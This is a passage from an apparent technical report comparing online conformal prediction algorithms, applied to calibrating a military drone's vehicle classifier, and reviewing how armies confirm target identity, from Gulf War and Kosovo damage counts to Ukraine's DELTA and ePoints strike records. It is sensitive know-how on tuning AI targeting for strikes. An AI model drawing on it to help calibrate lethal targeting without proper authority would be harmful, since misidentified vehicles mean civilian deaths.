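3. After a miss, raise each of those numbers by 0.9 times the step size. After a covered case, lower each by 0.1 times the step size.

Each group's number equals the step size times the count of its misses beyond 10% of its images. If the numbers stay small, every group's coverage approaches 90%. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that the numbers grow no faster than the square root of the total number of images. With four groups and a step size of 1, the bound after 1,000 images is 71, so coverage in a group of 200 images could be off by 35 percentage points.

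In the paper's tests on stock prices, airfoil noise and census data, the numbers stayed below a small constant, and coverage converged much faster than the bound suggests. The paper conjectures that a better bound holds when each case is either fully inside or fully outside a group. However, the main tests used a step size of 1, at which a single miss moves the cut-off by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps this large bring coverage to its target quickly, but they also push the sets towards the trivial pattern of alternating between listing everything and listing very little. The paper acknowledges that its regret bound becomes useless at a constant step size.

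Bastani and colleagues' method aims for multivalid coverage, which means 90% coverage for each combination of group and cut-off. It divides the possible cut-offs into narrow ranges and records how often each range has covered in each group. For a new image, it places the cut-off at the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, one that has covered too often in the image's groups and one that has covered too rarely.

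They tested the new method on 5,283 days of share prices for the chipmaker AMD, with 20 overlapping groups. The first group contained every day, the second every other day, the third every third day, and so on, and they added noise to each group. ACI's coverage was close to 90% overall but too low in most groups, while the new method's was close to 90% in all of them.

This precision requires many labels. The method used 40 ranges of cut-offs in most tests. If a unit spread 1,000 labelled images evenly over 40 ranges and four terrains, each combination of range and terrain would have about six images. Even with a perfect cut-off, coverage in each combination would have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

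Both methods also need to know which groups an image belongs to before they produce its prediction set. Groups can be defined by terrain, weather, sensor, time of day or the network's best guess, but not by the true vehicle type, which is still unknown at that point. Neither method can therefore guarantee 90% coverage of civilian cars as a group.

Other groups can sometimes be used in place of the true type. Suppose all 50 civilian cars are on one road, along with 50 other vehicles. If the drone covers 90% of the images from that road, it misses at most 10 vehicles, so it covers at least 40 of the cars. But if cars make up 5% of the images in every group, the drone can miss all of them and still reach 90% coverage in each group.

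Separate cut-offs for each label solve this problem when the unit later learns the true labels. "Civilian car" enters a set if its score is at or below the civilian-car cut-off, and the unit updates that cut-off only when a vehicle turns out to be a civilian car. The direct rule's proof then applies to the civilian cars alone. With a starting cut-off of 0.82 and a step size of 0.05, the cut-off can never exceed 1.045. The number of misses can therefore exceed 10% of the number of cars by at most (1.045 − 0.82)/0.05 = 4.5, so the drone misses at most nine of the first 50 cars, instead of all 50. If the network keeps mistaking cars for trucks, however, "civilian car" will appear in nearly every set.

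### Training-conditional regret

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) proposes a criterion closer to what a commander needs. Each step is scored by the absolute difference between 90% and the probability, given all past data, that the next set will cover the true outcome. Training-conditional regret is the expected sum of these differences.

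Gaps in opposite directions do not cancel in the average gap. If the drone covers 80% of vehicles in bad weather and 100% in good weather, and each kind of weather occurs half the time, long-run coverage is 90% but the average gap is 10 percentage points. For the trivial algorithm, the gap is 10 points on nine images and 90 points on the tenth, an average of 18. Liang and colleagues prove that the error in the expected long-run coverage is at most the average gap. A small average gap therefore ensures good long-run coverage, but long-run coverage can also be good when the average gap is large.

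They assume the images are independent, although their distribution may change. If the score function comes from separate data and the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T steps, their method's regret grows like √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no method that sets its cut-off from past scores can do better in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, three changes give an average gap of about two percentage points over 10,000 labelled images and about six over 1,000.

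The constants in the proof matter a lot for a unit with few labels. The method recalibrates when coverage over some recent stretch strays too far from the target, but the proof uses a very high threshold. Even if every prediction set missed, triggering a recalibration would take more than 980 images, and at a steady miss rate of 50% it would take at least 4,900. A practical version would need a lower threshold, which the theorem does not cover.

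Training-conditional regret also averages over whichever vehicle comes next, so a drone that misses every civilian car can have zero regret. Unlike the miss rate, it depends on probabilities that logs don't contain. An auditor has to estimate them by assuming that conditions stayed nearly constant over some period and counting the misses within it.

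## Algorithms that set their own speed of adaptation

Developers must choose ACI's step size before they know how fast the data will change. A step size of 0.005 suits a quiet front and 0.05 suits a week when a new decoy appears, but one campaign may include both. Several newer algorithms adjust how fast they adapt as outcomes arrive. Some of them require more information about each vehicle than ACI does, which matters because units can rarely confirm what a photographed vehicle was.

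### Several step sizes at once

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) introduces dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), which runs several copies of ACI side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. The paper's tests used eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each twice the one before.

The algorithm scores each copy with the pinball loss from the previous section, applied to error levels instead of cut-offs. Let beta_t be the highest error level at which the set for image t would still have contained the true label. With a 90% target, a copy's loss is 0.9 times the difference between its level and beta_t if its level was above beta_t, which means that its set missed the true label, and 0.1 times the difference if its level was below. For each image, the algorithm takes the following steps.

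1. Issue the set at the weighted average of the copies' levels.
2. When the true label arrives, multiply each copy's weight by exp(−2.76 × loss). The factor 2.76 follows from the paper's formula for eight copies, a 90% target and windows of 500 cases.
3. Take 0.1% of every weight and share the total equally among the copies, so that no copy drops out for good.
4. Update each copy's level with the ACI rule, according to whether its own set would have covered.

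Suppose the copies start with equal weights and a level of 0.1, and the drone then meets only decoys that a set covers only if it lists all four labels. After one miss, the fastest copy's level is below zero, while the slowest copy's has barely changed. The average level falls below zero after six misses, compared with three for ACI at a step size of 0.05 and 23 at 0.005. After a quiet period, the average takes more misses to fall below zero because the slow copies have most of the weight.

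Gibbs and Candès prove that in any window of a chosen length, the average loss is close to that of an ideal level that moves with the data. The excess loss the theorem allows shrinks as the window gets longer and grows with the total movement of the ideal level. However, the constants are large. For 500 labels and no change, one term of the bound is about 0.72, while the ideal level's average loss is 0.045. The theorem also requires a step size slightly above 1, but the largest step size tested was 0.128.

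DtACI keeps ACI's guarantee of long-run coverage only if the two constants in steps 2 and 3 shrink to zero over time. Gibbs and Candès advise against shrinking them, because the algorithm would then rely more on old data. They instead accept a long-run bias, which was too small to matter in their examples.

Their simulations compared DtACI with AgACI, an earlier method from Zaffran and colleagues that weights the copies by their performance over the whole past. The data jumped by small amounts, then by large ones, then by small ones again. DtACI increased its step size in the second phase and reduced it in the third, whereas AgACI was slow to increase it and never reduced it. When the data did not change, AgACI was slightly better, because DtACI keeps adjusting even then.

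DtACI worked with the same settings for both ways of scoring errors on the stock-volatility task from the original ACI paper, whereas ACI had needed a different step size for each. Coverage over 500-day windows varied about as much as it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès also grouped the days by the error level in use, and coverage was close to 90% in most groups. An algorithm that only alternated between sets that were too large and too small would have failed this check.

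### A new expert for every case

All of DtACI's copies run for the whole campaign. Bhatnagar and colleagues instead start a new copy, called an expert, at every labelled case and drop it after a preset number of cases. This lifetime is proportional to the largest power of two that divides the expert's starting case number, so the expert started at case 96 lasts 32 times as long as the one started at case 97. At any moment, some experts therefore cover only the latest few cases and others long stretches. The number of active experts grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

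Each expert moves its cut-off directly, with a step that shrinks as evidence builds up:

q_(t+1) = q_t + s(err_t − alpha) / √(sum of all squared values of (err − alpha) so far)

For scores between 0 and 1, the best value of s is about 0.58. After 1,000 quiet cases, one miss raises an expert's cut-off by about 0.055, but if a new expert's first case is a miss, its cut-off rises by 0.58, from 0.82 to well above 1. New experts start with no weight and gain weight only if their loss is lower than that of the combined cut-off. This keeps a single chance miss from disrupting the sets.

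This strongly adaptive method has low regret in windows of every length at once, while DtACI can match its rate only for one length chosen in advance. Its regret bound for a window of k cases is 15√(k(ln T + 1)), where T is the total number of labels. In a campaign with 10,000 labels, this bound exceeds the largest possible loss in any window shorter than about 2,800 cases. The method's coverage guarantee is also weaker than ACI's, because it applies to a randomised version and depends on how smoothly the experts' weights change.

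In the M4 forecasting test described earlier, the method made a modest difference with an accurate forecasting model and a much larger one with Prophet, the least accurate of the three models. The table shows results for the 4,227 daily series, with a target of 90%.

| Method | Overall coverage | Average error in each series' worst 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 59.9% | 61 points |
| DtACI on the error level | 76.7% | 40 points |
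| DtACI on the cut-off | 86.6% | 21 points |
| One expert run throughout | 86.2% | 22 points |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.7% | 17 points |

All five methods gave intervals of similar typical width. Most of the improvement over DtACI came from adjusting the cut-off directly instead of the error level. Adjusting the error level can only set the cut-off to a score that has already occurred, so it works poorly when a bad forecaster produces errors larger than any before. Using many experts removed another four or five points.

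Bhatnagar and colleagues also ran a test closer to the drone's task, in which a network classified photographs that switched between clean and badly degraded every 500 images. The strongly adaptive method and the single expert stayed closest to 90% coverage at the switches, with sets about as large as those of the other adaptive methods. The photographs were degraded by ordinary effects such as blur and noise, not by disguise, and the true label arrived after every image.

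### Feedback control and forecasts

Engineers use PID controllers to hold a quantity such as a room's temperature at a set value. These controllers respond to the latest error, the accumulated error and the trend. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction sets:

q_(t+1) = forecast + eta(err_t − alpha) + r_t(E_t)

E_t is the number of misses so far minus alpha times the number of cases. The function r_t changes little while E_t is near zero and rises to infinity at a limit. At that limit the set contains every label, so E_t can exceed the limit by at most one. So long-run coverage holds however poor the forecast is, as long as the forecast stays within a bounded range.

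In the paper's tests, the limit grows in proportion to t/log t, where t is the number of cases. If the limit is 45 misses after 1,000 cases, it is about 340 after 10,000, and the guaranteed maximum gap from the target falls only from 4.6 to 3.4 percentage points. This guarantee is much weaker than ACI's, but it leaves more freedom to keep the sets informative.

With a very small step size, the accumulated-error term steadied coverage for most of the Google share-price series, but coverage began to swing more towards the end. The paper attributes the swings partly to E_t counting the whole record, which lets earlier covered cases offset a new run of misses. Counting only recent outcomes would reduce the problem.

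The forecast is the more novel part, because it can change the cut-off before any miss occurs. In late 2020 and early 2021, the official ensemble forecast of COVID-19 deaths in California used intervals meant to cover the outcome 80% of the time, but they missed it eight times in ten weeks. With the controller, they missed three times. The forecasting model had data from all 50 states, and most had their winter wave at about the same time, so errors elsewhere gave information about California.

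A drone unit could use a fog forecast in the same way and raise the cut-off before take-off. It could also use reports of misses from a neighbouring unit. But no forecast will anticipate a decoy that nobody has seen, and forecasting adds noise when the scores follow no pattern. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw this added noise with Amazon's share price, and they advise developers to design the forecasting model as carefully as the main one.

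### Steps that shrink

The methods described so far never stop adjusting the cut-off, even if the data stop changing. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the direct rule converge by shrinking its steps. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the cut-off can reach the right value from any starting point. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that chance outcomes eventually stop moving the cut-off. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) meet both conditions. If the data are independent draws from one source, the cut-off converges to the correct value, provided this value is unique.

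On arbitrary data, the miss rate after T cases is within (B + eta_1)/(eta_T × T) of alpha, where B is the largest possible score and eta_t is the step size at case t. If the drone starts with a step size of 1 and shrinks it as t^(−0.6), the bound is 13 percentage points after 1,000 labels and five after 10,000. With a constant step size of 0.05, the bound falls to five points after 420 labels.

With these steps, after 1,000 cases the drone has to miss 13 new decoys in a row to get from a cut-off of 0.82 to a set containing all labels. After 10,000 cases, it has to miss 51. Developers can reset the step size when they suspect a change, for example after an intelligence report about decoys. Occasional resets weaken the coverage guarantee but don't remove it. One reset halfway through 10,000 cases roughly doubles the bound, from five points to ten.

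Angelopoulos and colleagues compared this rule with a constant step size of 0.05 on electricity demand in New South Wales. The constant step gave steadier coverage over windows of 1,000 cases but much less steady true coverage at each moment. After a chance run of misses, the constant-step rule produces oversized sets, which pull the recent average back to 90%.

### Revising old scores

When a unit retrains its network during a campaign, many of its calibration scores still come from earlier versions. After a large change, these scores may reflect errors that the new network no longer makes, which keeps the cut-off too high. In *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2026, first posted in 2025), Jun and Ohn recompute every score in a recent window whenever a new outcome arrives.

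A model usually fits its own training cases too well, so each revised score must come from a model trained without that case. With 250 stored cases, this would normally require 250 retrained models per new outcome. Jun and Ohn avoid this by using linear smoothers, which are models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes. For these models, the error on case i without that case in the training data is

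(outcome_i − fitted value_i) / (1 − S_i)

where S_i is the weight of outcome i in its own fitted value. If the outcome is 10, the fitted value is 9 and S_i is 0.5, the error is 2 instead of 1. With further shortcuts for updating the model, the computing cost per step grows with the square of the window length instead of its fourth power. ACI or one of its successors still sets the error level, so the long-run guarantee carries over.

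In a simulation with 1,000 cases and a sudden change after the 250th, ACI with unrevised scores reached 95.5% coverage against a target of 90%, with an average interval width of 4.13. Revising the scores brought coverage to 90.5% and the width to 2.89. In a second simulation, with a nonlinear relation, revision reduced the width by 19%. In both simulations, the old scores made the intervals too wide rather than causing too many misses. On AIG's share price around the 2008 financial crisis, the competing methods lost coverage abruptly and recovered gradually, while revision kept coverage nearly constant.

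The unit can't use the shortcut directly because the method predicts numbers and the drone's neural network is not a linear smoother. Jun and Ohn suggest approximate versions for other stable models as future work. They set the window at 250 cases by hand, and its length had a large effect on the results.

### A betting rule without a step size

*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona) removes the step size altogether by treating calibration as an investment problem. An imaginary investor starts with wealth W = 1 and divides it between two stocks, one that pays after a miss and one that pays after a covered case. If N of the first t − 1 sets missed, the share in the first stock is λ = (N + 0.5)/t, and the next cut-off is

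W(λ − alpha) / (alpha(1 − alpha)).

A miss multiplies W by λ/alpha, and a covered case multiplies it by (1 − λ)/(1 − alpha). A run of misses raises both W and λ, so the cut-off can grow very quickly. This suits price forecasts, whose errors have no known upper limit.

The paper also shows that low linearized regret ensures coverage for any algorithm, which low ordinary regret does not. Linearized regret replaces each loss with a straight line that has the same slope at the chosen cut-off. These slopes add up to the gap between the actual and the intended number of misses. If that gap is large, some distant fixed cut-off has a much lower total loss on the straight lines, so linearized regret is high. For the drone, the resulting bound on the portfolio rule's coverage error is 5.5 percentage points after 1,000 labels, without any tuning.

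The formula gives a positive cut-off only if λ exceeds alpha, so the past miss rate must be slightly above its target. To hold a cut-off of 0.82, the drone needs about 130 misses in the first 1,000 cases instead of 100. After 10,000 cases, it needs about 1,112 instead of 1,000, which is a smaller excess as a share of cases. The rule also reacts strongly to a single miss, which at 1,000 cases raises the cut-off from 0.82 to about 1.10, and the next three sets list all four labels.

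In the paper's test on American Express share prices, with a target of 95%, the portfolio rule covered 93.2% and never missed more than four days in a row. Bhatnagar and colleagues' single expert, with a step size tuned in hindsight, covered 94.8% and missed at most three in a row. The portfolio rule's intervals were narrower on average, at 14.8 against 16.4, partly because it missed more often. When the researchers varied the target and compared methods at equal coverage, the portfolio rule still had the narrowest intervals. DtACI, which did well on volatility, covered 95.6% here, but at least one in ten of its intervals was infinite.

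### What a strict long-run guarantee costs

As described earlier, a rule that corrects its miss rate quickly has to move the cut-off even when the data are stable. In November 2026, Gui and colleagues established the minimum penalty for this. They consider algorithms whose number of misses after T cases stays within κT^(1 − β) of alpha × T on every possible sequence, so that the miss rate is within κT^(−β) of alpha. A larger β means a stricter limit, and constant-step ACI has β = 1.

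They then suppose that the data are independent draws from one source, and add up the gaps between true coverage and its target over T cases. This sum is the training-conditional regret from the previous section. The smallest sum that any algorithm can guarantee grows like T^(max(1/2, β)). For β up to 1/2, this is √T, the same rate as for ordinary split conformal prediction. For larger β, it is T^β, which grows faster.

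Some of the error comes from learning the cut-off. After t cases, the coverage of an estimated cut-off is typically off by about 1/√t, and these errors add up to about √T over T cases. No algorithm can avoid this, even when there is no limit on misses.

The other part comes from enforcing the limit, and it remains even if the algorithm knows the correct cut-off. Over 10,000 stable cases, chance alone gives the number of misses a standard deviation of 30. If κ = 1, the permitted deviation is 631 for β = 0.3, 100 for β = 0.5 and 16 for β = 0.7. Chance deviations rarely exceed the first two limits but often exceed the third, and the algorithm must then correct for them.

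A rough count explains the rate T^β. If the permitted deviation is L, the number of misses drifts to the edge of its range by chance after about L² cases. The algorithm then makes about L corrections before the number drifts away from the edge again. Over T cases this gives (T/L²) × L = T/L corrections, which equals T^β when L = T^(1 − β).

Truncated split conformal prediction, described earlier, attains the best possible rate. It forces a full or empty set only when the number of misses could leave its permitted range. Let E be the number of misses minus alpha times the number of cases so far. For case t, the set includes every label if another miss would push E above κt^(1 − β), and it is empty if another covered case would push E below −κt^(1 − β).

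The algorithm still updates the ordinary cut-off using every case, including those with forced sets. Even with "no cost in rate", the proof allows up to twice the error of split conformal prediction plus a constant.

ACI with shrinking steps can meet the same limits on misses, but its accumulated error grows faster, like T^((1 + β)/2). This is because its cut-off keeps fluctuating by about the square root of the step size. At β = 1/2, the error grows like T^(3/4) instead of T^(1/2). In simulations with 250,000 cases and 500 repetitions, ACI accumulated more error than the truncated method at β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, even though it started at the correct cut-off.

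Those simulated data never changed, and the truncated method does badly when data change. Suppose the drone has missed exactly 100 of its first 1,000 images and then sees only the new decoys. With κ = 1 and β = 1/2, it misses 35 decoys before the limit forces it to output a set containing every label. If the decoys instead appear after 10,000 images, with the same 10% miss rate until then, it misses 111.

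### Speed, stability and labels

The table's second column shows how many new decoys in a row the drone would miss before its prediction set included every label, after 1,000 quiet cases and after 10,000. The calculation starts from a cut-off of 0.82, except for DtACI.

| Method | Misses before an all-labels set | In quiet periods | Settings to choose | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rule, step size 0.05 | 4; 4 | Keeps fluctuating | Step size | Covered or not |
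| DtACI | 6 from equal weights, more after a quiet spell | Fluctuates slightly | Defaults work in many settings | True label |
| Single expert | 4; 11 | Steadier over time | Range of scores | Covered or not |
| Strongly adaptive | Depends on the newest experts' weights | New experts keep some movement | Range of scores, lifetimes | True label |
| PID control, step size 0.1 | 2, ignoring the other two terms | Depends on the forecast | Step size, limit, forecasting model | Covered or not; true label for forecasts |
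| Shrinking steps | 13; 51 | Converges | Rate of decay, resets | Covered or not |
| Retrospective adjustment | Not applicable to the drone's network | Narrow intervals | Window length | True value and stored inputs |
| Universal portfolio | 1; 2 | All-labels sets after many misses | None | Covered or not |
| Truncated split conformal | 35; 111 | Nearly as steady as split conformal | β and κ | True label |

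The fastest methods in the table are generally the least steady. For a drone that may encounter a new decoy at any time, the single expert is a reasonable compromise because it reacts within a few misses early in a campaign and has few settings. Shrinking steps with resets suit a unit that expects warning of a change. The truncated method needs other safeguards to catch a run of 35 misses.

The last column may matter more than the others. To learn whether the set {tank, decoy} contained the true class, the unit only has to rule out a truck or a civilian car, and a second look from the air might be enough for that. DtACI and the strongly adaptive method require the true class itself, tank or decoy, because they calculate how other cut-offs would have performed.

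At two confirmed vehicles a week, a unit needs almost five years to collect 500 labels, the window for which Gibbs and Candès set DtACI's weights. It needs almost ten years to reach the first figure in the table's second column. With so few labels, finding ways to obtain more outcomes matters more than the choice of algorithm.

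## What labels a deployed weapon system can obtain

Most tests of online conformal methods use data where the true answer becomes known without extra work, such as the next day's share price. But when a drone photographs a vehicle, someone has to find out what it was. Armed forces usually examine a target to learn whether an attack worked, not what the target was.

### Four questions about one strike

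Suppose the drone outputs the set {tank} and a second drone attacks the vehicle. Afterwards people may ask whether the vehicle was a tank, whether the weapon hit it, whether the hit damaged it, and whether the attack was lawful. Only the answer to the first question determines whether the set contained the true label.

Whether the weapon hit, whether it did damage and whether the attack was lawful are poor substitutes for the object's true class when checking a prediction set. A weapon can hit and burn an inflatable decoy even though the set omitted "decoy", and it can miss a real tank that the set correctly included. Lawfulness depends on further facts. An attack on a correctly identified tank can be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians nearby is excessive, and an attack on a misidentified car is not automatically unlawful if the attackers took every feasible precaution.

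Confusing whether a weapon hit its target with whether the prediction set contained the true label can make measured coverage too low or too high. Suppose a unit attacks 100 vehicles that were each given the set {tank}, and 90 are tanks and 10 are decoys, so true coverage is 90%. The weapons hit 63 of the tanks and nine of the decoys. If the unit counts every hit as covered and every failed attack as not covered, it measures coverage of 72%. If it keeps only the hits and assumes each one was a tank, it measures 100%.

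Militaries judge a strike afterwards through battle damage assessment. The official US definition, which Rauch (2002) quotes in *Assessing Airpower's Effects*, divides it into physical damage, loss of function and the effect on the target's wider system. All three parts concern damage, on the assumption that the target was what the attackers believed it to be.

### How soon the evidence arrives

Video from the attacking aircraft usually arrives first. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to Rauch, planners could have tapes from some types of aircraft about four hours after landing. Tapes from A-10s and F-16s showed the weapon's release but generally not its impact, and on tapes from other aircraft the fireball often hid the damage. A modern attack drone sends its video live. The last few seconds may be the best evidence anyone gets of a vehicle's type, because the camera comes within metres of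 it. But Ukrainian crews told Shevko (*Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*, 2025) that the feed sometimes cuts out just before impact.

Labels from later surveillance can take hours or days to arrive. In Vietnam, about 12 hours typically passed between photographing a missile site and sending out a report on it, while the enemy could move the site in four hours. In the Gulf War, units in the field often waited several days for assessments from the national imagery centre. Precision weapons also made damage harder to see in the images, because they can leave only a small hole in a target and do most of their damage inside.

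Staff procedures and competing demands for aircraft can also delay labels. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a US test programme that observed large exercises in Korea. Staff there took up to four hours to post assessments on the command's website, and a mismatch between two versions of a message format caused a 24-hour backlog. The programme also found that officers looking for the next day's targets constantly competed for surveillance aircraft with officers checking the current day's. Some commanders avoid the wait by accepting a computer model's prediction of the damage. Such a prediction cannot serve as a label for coverage, because the model assumes that the target was the intended one.

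Analysts who review images also make errors, and whether they underestimate or overestimate damage depends on the image. After the Second World War, American surveyors compared photo interpreters' reports with the damage on the ground. For every type of target, they found hidden damage that the interpreters had not reported. In photographs taken during a raid, fire and smoke often suggested more damage than there was.

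Inspectors on the ground give the most reliable labels because they can touch a wreck and tell painted plywood from steel. But an army can seldom get inspectors to the wrecks while the fighting lasts. After the Kosovo war of 1999, a NATO team reached the first strike sites in early July. By then the most recent site was four weeks old and some were three months old, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000).

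Investigations of civilian harm cover only attacks that someone has questioned, so they label cases in which errors are far more common than usual. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on several thousand incidents. In some, forces mistook civilians for a military target. In others, they lost track of a threatening vehicle and followed a civilian one instead. The second kind of mistake may not be a coverage failure. If the drone correctly labels a tank and the operator later attacks a car that has taken its place on the screen, the prediction set for the tank contained the true label, and the drone may never have classified the car. An investigator's finding becomes a usable label only if someone can match it to the right image.

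Lewis and Ilachinski use the US drone strike on a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021 as a test case for their proposals. The Pentagon acknowledged on 17 September that the strike had killed ten civilians. The world's press was paying attention to that strike, but an attack on a lone car on a rural road might never be investigated.

### Claims and later counts in the Gulf War and Kosovo

Before the ground offensive of 1991, US Central Command estimated that air attacks had destroyed 388 tanks in three Iraqi Republican Guard divisions. A congressional study later checked the figure against extensive aerial photography and found it exaggerated by at least 100% and perhaps 134%, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*. That puts the true number between about 166 and 194. Intelligence officers at first accepted 75% of the kills that A-10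 pilots claimed, but only a third by the end of the war.

Pilots could not always identify a target even while they were attacking it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an evaluation by the US Congress's audit office, drew on interviews with more than 100 pilots. They reported being unable to tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. Cloud, smoke and high humidity degraded their sensors. Tank and truck are two of the drone's four labels, so a pilot in this position could not supply the true label.

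Missing evidence can also be mistaken for failure. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Operation Desert Storm*, found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9% of launches of the Patriot, a missile that intercepts other missiles, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The Army had not collected performance data, so nobody could tell how many of the remaining launches had missed.

The best-documented dispute is from Kosovo. The counts below come from RAND's *Disjointed War*, except the Yugoslav army's claims, which come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000).

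| Source of the count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

The counts disagree partly because they measure different things. NATO's 93 were vehicles "successfully struck", which a British defence minister told Parliament meant destroyed or damaged (Hansard, 2000). Inspectors found 26 of them destroyed on the ground, 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, and Newsweek counted only the tanks. Officials also confused vehicles struck with vehicles destroyed. In an account carried by RFE/RL, a diplomat said that pilots had reported hitting 181 tanks and that NATO had proved 93 of them destroyed.

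The fate of the other 67 is disputed. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the Yugoslavs had weeks to remove damaged vehicles and used about a hundred heavy transporters to do it. RAND replies that they had few such transporters, that inspectors found no drag marks, and that Yugoslavia's declared stock of tanks fell by only nine during 1999, although it questions how reliable those declarations are. Neither source is neutral, since the magazine belongs to the Air Force Association and RAND wrote its study for the Army. The 26 wrecks are firm evidence of destruction. The evidence for the 93 hits is weaker, but some of it came from imagery taken soon after the attacks.

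NATO's method was strict by wartime standards. About 200 people worked for nine weeks on 1,955 pilot reports and accepted a strike only if a second source supported it. Between a third and a half of the reports failed this test, though those attacks may still have hit their targets.

The most relevant figure for coverage is the 25 of 1,102 accepted strikes (2.3%) that had hit decoys. These are only the decoys that somebody recognised, so the true number could be much higher, and 2.3% is not the rate at which pilots misidentified targets. RAND reports that a strike counted as successful if the weapon had gone to what appeared to be a valid target, and that the second source could be video from the pilot's own cockpit. A decoy good enough to fool the pilot could also fool an analyst watching that video.

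### Ukraine's stream of filmed strikes

Ukraine now collects far more evidence than NATO had in 1999, including the largest known stream of labelled strikes. Its DELTA system, a shared digital map of the battlefield, takes in drone video, satellite data and reports from troops. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. The monthly total was 257,264 by October, according to Averre (2026) in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*.

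The stream exists largely because Ukraine rewards units for supplying it. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, or ePoints, which began as a pilot in August 2024, units upload video of their strikes and earn points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment. Each claim needs at least two videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Usually one comes from the attacking drone and the other from a reconnaissance drone watching from a distance. Analysts in Kyiv then check each claim. This is a much stronger test than relying on an A-10 pilot's word, and the second video shows the strike from an angle that the attacker's camera lacks.

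With a step size of 0.005, ACI needs 3,620 labels to guarantee a miss rate within five percentage points of its target. At June's rate, those labels would arrive in about 13 hours if every strike supplied a true label and one classifier had issued every set. But the strikes come from many units with different cameras and software. More than 420 units had joined by mid-2025. If that many had shared June's total equally, each would have had about 480 confirmed strikes that month, far more than the two vehicles a week that the drone's unit can confirm.

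Many of those strikes are of no use to a vehicle classifier. Of the 820,000 engagement reports the ministry counted over the past year, almost 240,000 concerned soldiers. Russian drones make up another large share, with 408,000 hits between January and late October 2026, according to the ministry's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026).

The analysts' categories are a further limitation. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, one analyst says they sort claims into "hit" and "destroyed", which answer the second and third questions. The scheme also records the type of target, because a tank earns more points than a truck, so the analysts must also judge what the vehicle was. But they judge it from video that the crew has already submitted as showing a strike on, say, a tank.

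### Misses, wrong targets and targets left alone

ePoints rewards confirmed results, so its totals are counts of hits. The 820,000 engagement reports appear to be hits as well, since the website of the President of Ukraine gives nearly the same number for targets that drones struck in the previous year.

Mission Control, a newer part of DELTA, covers more missions than ePoints. In *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*, the ministry quoted Fedorov, the defence minister, as saying that the completed missions visible through ePoints were "not enough". Every drone crew now enters its operational data in Mission Control, which replaced two paper forms in early 2026. Troops recorded 1.8 million mission results there in September, about seven times the number of hits confirmed in October. Reconnaissance and supply flights may account for some of the difference. However, RBC-Ukraine's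 *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) describes the records as strike missions, of which the module held more than three million by October. If that is right, the log probably contains a very large number of failed attacks.

Recording failed attacks would remove one bias, because the data would no longer include only the vehicles that the unit's weapons hit. It would not supply the true label, since a crew that logs "missed" has not recorded whether the vehicle was a tank, a decoy or a farmer's truck. For measuring coverage, records of targets that turned out to be something else, and of vehicles that crews watched but did not attack, would be more useful than another hundred thousand hits. Public accounts of the system don't make clear whether crews keep such records.

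### What the rewards do to the record

A unit gets credit for a strike only if there is a second video of it. One of Shevko's interviewees flies missions 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front, where no other drone can film the result, so his unit gets no credit for them. Confirmed strikes therefore over-represent places where a reconnaissance drone can hover. If the strike drone's classifier does worse on vehicles deep in the rear, its coverage will be higher on confirmed strikes than on all strikes.

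The points also affect which targets crews attack. A destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, while an infantryman was at first worth two or three. Some teams chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close, so officials raised the reward for infantry in steps to 12. Fedorov told the BBC that he could see motivation change when the values changed. For a classifier, this is a label shift caused by the drone's own side. New point values could change the mix of labels overnight, even if the enemy's forces stayed the same.

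Different claims sometimes refer to the same target. A soldier complained to the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some units attack already disabled vehicles to earn more points. CBS News reported that NATO cut its Kosovo totals partly because pilots had struck the same targets several times. Repeated strikes on one wreck would fill the drone's calibration set with near-duplicates. Wrecks also don't represent the targets the drone will meet next, because damage can make them easier or harder to recognize than working tanks.

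Rewards might also make crews less honest about what they hit. A crew that suspects it has burned a decoy has little reason to say so if the video appears to show a tank. None of the crews in these accounts describes doing this, and the analysts' review limits how many false labels could result. The accounts come from a few soldiers, so they show that the distortions they describe occur but not how often.

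### Judgement as a substitute for the true label

Ukraine has the largest collection of labelled battlefield images, with millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. The collection does not depend on strikes. Ukraine uses it to train the models that detect targets in DELTA, and in March 2026 began opening it to allied companies. DELTA carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, and an AI platform called Avengers searches streams for enemy equipment.

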